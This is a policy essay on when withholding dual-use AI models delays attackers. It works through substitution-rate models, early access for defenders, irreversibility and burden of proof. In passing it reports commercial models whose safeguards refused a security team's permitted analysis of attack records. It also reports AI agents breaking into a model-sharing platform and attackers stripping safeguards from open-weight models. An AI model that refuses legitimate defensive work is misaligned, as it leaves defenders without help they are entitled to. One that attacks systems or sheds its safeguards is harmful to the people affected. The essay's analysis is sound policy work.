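If one company stays outside an agreement, its customers may still have to wait until it can supply what the others withhold. How much that delay helps depends largely on whether anyone uses it to prepare. A decision-maker therefore has to estimate who would wait, for how long, and how other suppliers would respond in the meantime.

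### Who has to wait?

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models what happens when a developer withholds an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. Each actor gets an adequate substitute at a random time. An actor's substitution rate is roughly its chance per year of getting one while the restriction holds, and Commey assumes this rate is constant. At a rate of 0.95 a year, an actor who still has no substitute has about an 8 percent chance of getting one in the next month. The chance over a full year is 61 percent rather than 95 percent, because the later months count only if the actor hasn't already found a substitute.

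An actor may have several routes to a substitute, such as building one, stealing one, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a rival's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by the total:

expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

Commey gives sophisticated attackers a total rate of 0.95 per year, for an average wait of 1.05 years. Defenders with few resources, such as volunteers who maintain free software, get a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years on average. With these numbers, withholding the model delays the defenders more than the attackers. Releasing it would raise the attackers' chance of having the ability a year later by 39 percentage points, from 61 to 100 percent, and the defenders' chance by 50 points. If the attackers' rate were 0.2 and the defenders' 1.5, release would raise the attackers' chance by 82 points and the defenders'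 by only 22.

These results show who is delayed, but it also matters how much each group gains from the model, and an attacker may gain much more than a defender. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have almost no other way to get the ability, so a release gives them nearly all of it. Built-in safeguards may still deter them, even though a skilled attacker can remove those safeguards from an open-weight model.

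Some attackers, such as a government with its own model, already have a substitute. The availability argument is sound for them, since withholding another model takes nothing away from them. Commey concludes that withholding then makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough permanent harm, to outweigh what defenders lose.

Commey compared four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publishing them at once with safeguards, and publishing them at once with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards came out best in 44 percent and keeping the model hosted in 18 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and Commey chose the inputs for illustration. The share for hosting fell to 8 percent with a narrower range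 of assumptions and rose to 32 percent with a wider one.

### Letting the rates respond

Commey's model holds the substitution rates fixed when it compares policies. Commey leaves for later work how attackers' efforts would change with the severity of a restriction. The example below, which is not Commey's, relaxes the assumption of fixed rates. It uses Commey's total rate of 0.95 for attackers and, further on, Commey's value for the defenders' speed.

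Suppose a developer sells access to a hosted model with safeguards against hacking, and a criminal group wants an equivalent that it can run unsupervised. The group could get one from independent work (at a rate of 0.40 a year), from a rival developer's release (0.25), or from someone who copies the hosted model through paid access (0.30). The developer considers selling only to verified customers, which would prevent the copying. But the restriction might also lead others to work harder on a substitute, which would add a fourth rate.

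| | Total rate per year | Expected wait | Defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying route open | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 70% |
| Copying route closed | 0.65 | 1.54 years | 76% |
| Closed, with extra effort of 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.18 years | 72% |
| Closed, with extra effort of 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.87 years | 67% |

Closing the route delays the group by almost six months if nobody responds, and by about six weeks if the extra effort has a rate of 0.20. At a rate of 0.50, the group gets its substitute about two months sooner than it would have without the restriction.

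A restriction causes a delay as long as the extra effort stays below 0.30, the rate of the route the restriction closes. A decision-maker can therefore judge whether it delays or backfires without knowing the rates of the other routes, but the size of the delay depends on them. Suppose nobody responds to the restriction. If the remaining routes had a total rate of 0.20, closing the copying route would gain three years. If their total rate were 3, it would gain eleven days, and a critic would be nearly right to call the restriction pointless.

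Extra effort also takes time to organize. If the extra 0.50 begins only after a year, the expected wait is 1.19 years, so the restriction still gains about seven weeks on average. With the restriction, the group is less likely to have a substitute throughout the first two and a half years, and more likely to have one afterward. Chip controls could follow the same pattern over a longer period.

The last column of the table concerns early access. Suppose the developer gives selected defenders the model a year before publishing its weights. They succeed if they put protection in place before the group gets a substitute and before the year is up. With a defenders' rate of μ, a group's rate of λ and a head start of τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

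μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the group if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes within the head start. The table uses Commey's value for μ, 2.5 a year, so the defenders need about five months on average.

Closing the copying route raises the defenders' chance from 70 to 76 percent. Doubling their speed instead would raise it to 84 percent, so helping defenders work faster can do more than making attackers wait longer.

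### What is the delay for?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use it to strengthen computer networks, stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

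Toner does not expect restrictions to keep a particular ability from criminals permanently, because reproducing it quickly gets cheaper. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster may need only a good gaming chip a couple of years later, so a government trying to keep blocking it would have to watch more and more people. A restriction on who can build the most powerful models is easier to sustain, since those models still need enormous numbers of chips. Export controls on chips are therefore better suited to slowing a rival country's best developers than to stopping criminals.

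Defenders may be slow to use a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of free software, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

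By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of fixes for 629. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, but only 15 fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, checked 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

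Organizations that repair their own software have fixed flaws faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

These counts don't give a value for μ, because many of the reports were recent and a fix protects nobody until users install it. But an average of five months looks optimistic for volunteers. If the defenders in the example needed two years on average, they would finish first only 26 percent of the time. Closing the copying route would raise this to 30 percent.

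Defenses may take even longer to build in biology. In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI might soon help people weaponize a pandemic virus, while defending against one takes years even in the best case. If he is right, a one-year delay would be too short for most vaccines, but it could be long enough for a simpler measure, such as the new US rules on DNA screening, which take full effect after eleven months.

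Some researchers would put most of the effort into defenses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions gain a few months at most, so governments should urgently invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They point out that free tools have long found software flaws far faster than people can, and that defenders came to rely on them. But defenses take time to build, so even a few months can help a government that has a plan and money ready.

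### A procedure

A decision-maker could work through seven steps:

1. Name the actors. These include the people the restriction should hinder and those it would affect by accident. Export limits on encryption did little against a careful spy but a lot to the millions of people who used whatever came with their computers.

2. Test for each actor whether the alternative is equivalent for the harmful use, and whether that actor could really use it. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but according to Commey, its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A government can do that easily. A lone hacker would probably have to use a hosting company, which might notice the misuse.

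3. Sort the other supply into independent, derived and induced. Only the independent supply can be treated as fixed. For goods with a market price, the replacement share gives a first estimate of the total effect. For copyable goods, the date of the first public copy matters most.

4. Ask who would join, and what would persuade them. Some suppliers may want a treaty or a conditional promise, and others may respond only to pressure. US export law brings in negotiation only after officials have found foreign availability, but the chance of success should be part of the original decision.

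5. Estimate the delay for each actor, then write down who will use the time, for what, and by when. "Giving defenders time" is too vague to check. A useful plan might name the hospitals that will have updated their systems by June.

6. Count the costs to legitimate users, including defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its security team asked commercial hosted models to analyze the attack, but their safeguards refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran itself.

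7. Set a review date and the conditions for lifting the restriction. Commey suggests reopening a decision when new foreign weights appear, when running a model becomes much cheaper, when people remove a model's safeguards, or when defenders fail to deliver the protection they promised.

The last step is impossible without an agreed aim. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner said there was very little clarity or agreement about the goal of the US chip controls. Politicians could support them simply because they would hurt China, without saying how to tell whether they were working. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging if the aim is to keep China's total computing power down until 2030, but much less so if the aim is to prevent a Chinese chip industry.

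If the first two steps show that every relevant actor already has an equivalent that nobody can take back, the decision-maker can call the restriction futile and skip the forecasts.

### Who should have to prove it?

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about who should bear the burden of proof when a risk is uncertain. A paper from the Cato Institute quotes the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, in which a group of environmentalists said the burden should fall on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under that rule, a developer would have to prove a model was safe before releasing it.

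The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of such a rule is "literally paralyzing", because both acting and doing nothing create risks. Releasing a model may help an attacker, but withholding it may leave a hospital with security flaws that the model would have found. A rule that required proof of safety for each choice would forbid both.

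Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, argue that a restriction needs stronger justification the more it rests on harms that have not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and skips the normal process of government. The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos had at least the first two features, since it burdened a company and its customers mainly because of what future attackers might do. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, although the order took away a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

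It seems fairer to make each side prove the claims it relies on. A developer that says others already offer the same thing should name them, publish comparisons and show that the relevant people can get access. A government that expects those suppliers to stop, or to fall behind, should say which ones and why. A critic who warns that a restriction would backfire should name the suppliers who would expand. If some of the government's evidence is secret, a judge or an outside expert with a security clearance could examine it.

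A decision-maker should not rely on the developer's word alone, whichever policy the developer prefers. As Commey notes, a company that sells hosted access profits from withholding weights even if this gives defenders no useful time. A company that publishes its weights may gain customers for its other products, while other people suffer from the misuse.

That still leaves cases in which neither side can prove much. Here the decision should depend partly on which mistake is easier to correct.

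### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A developer can publish a model's weights later if keeping the model hosted proves to be a mistake, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes how it can be worth giving something up to keep one's options open while more information arrives, and that principle applies to this choice.

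Suppose releasing a model has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, with a value of 100, and a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, with a value of −300. Publishing the weights now is worth 20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), so it looks reasonable.

But suppose six months of testing would reveal which kind of model it is, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. Testing first, and publishing only if the model is harmless, is worth 72 (0.8 × 90). If the developer could instead host the model and withdraw it after it had done 30 units of damage, immediate release would be worth 74 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30), assuming the hosted version is just as useful. Six months of testing is therefore well worth it before an open release, but slightly worse than immediate release if the model is hosted.

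Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. It achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already public or soon will be.

Restrictions can also have permanent effects. A long ban that leads a rival to build factories is hard to reverse, so it needs better evidence at the start than a short limit on one hosted model, such as the June order, which is almost fully reversible.

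Irreversibility alone does not settle the matter. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) roughly estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Yet Greenblatt thinks releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study AI safety and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Both might reduce the larger risk that humans lose control of far more powerful systems, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30 percent.

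Because the deaths are much more certain than the benefit, Greenblatt would not campaign for release. But Greenblatt advises people who worry mainly about losing control of AI not to campaign against it either. Greenblatt's view would change for models that could speed up AI research by about half, or that could survive and copy themselves without human help. It would also change if companies gave outside safety researchers much better access to hosted models, since open weights would then add less.

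The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year compares a world that has such open-weight models with one that has none, so it measures how many lives would be saved if every developer held back. A single developer that held back would save lives at that rate only until somebody else published an equivalent model, and would save hardly any if one were already public. The benefits of release would shrink in the same way, because safety researchers could study the model that was already public.

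### Guesses, excuses and old controls

One objection to this approach is that the rates are guesses, and a formula can make guesses look more precise than they are. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how many people would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

However, guessing is hard to avoid, because someone who calls a restriction pointless is also guessing that the other routes are very fast or that new effort will cancel out any delay. Writing the numbers down at least shows which one the conclusion depends on. In the example, it depends on whether the extra effort would exceed 0.30. Two people who disagree about every other rate can still agree that this is the question to settle and look for evidence about it.

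Decision-makers who rely on results will be slow to correct bad guesses. The criminal group has a 61 percent chance of getting a substitute within a year if the copying route is open and a 48 percent chance if it is closed and nobody responds, so a substitute that appears in the first year is weak evidence that the restriction failed. Reviewers would learn more from earlier signs, such as how many copying accounts the developer still finds, how much rivals are spending, and how the gap between models changes over several releases.

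A second objection is that "supply will respond" can excuse any restriction. A supporter can credit the restriction if substitutes are scarce, and if they are plentiful can say that other countries are about to join or that there would have been even more without it. Critics can likewise blame the restriction for every new foreign factory. The best protection is to make each side commit to a forecast. An official might predict that no open-weight model will reach a specified level of hacking ability before next December, and agree to drop the restriction if one does.

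The third objection is that controls remain in place after the reasons for them are gone. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to escalate, because people will get around each one and officials will then ask for broader powers. They note that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance. They also ask supporters to say where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or require a license for every release. Even a repealed rule can cause lasting damage, as the rules that led to export-grade encryption keys did.

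An expiry date helps, especially if officials must present new evidence to renew the restriction. It can also reduce induced supply, since few investors will build a factory that needs ten years of protection if the protection may end after two. But a buyer with large stocks may wait for the date to pass, and if officials always renew the restriction, investors will soon believe it is permanent.
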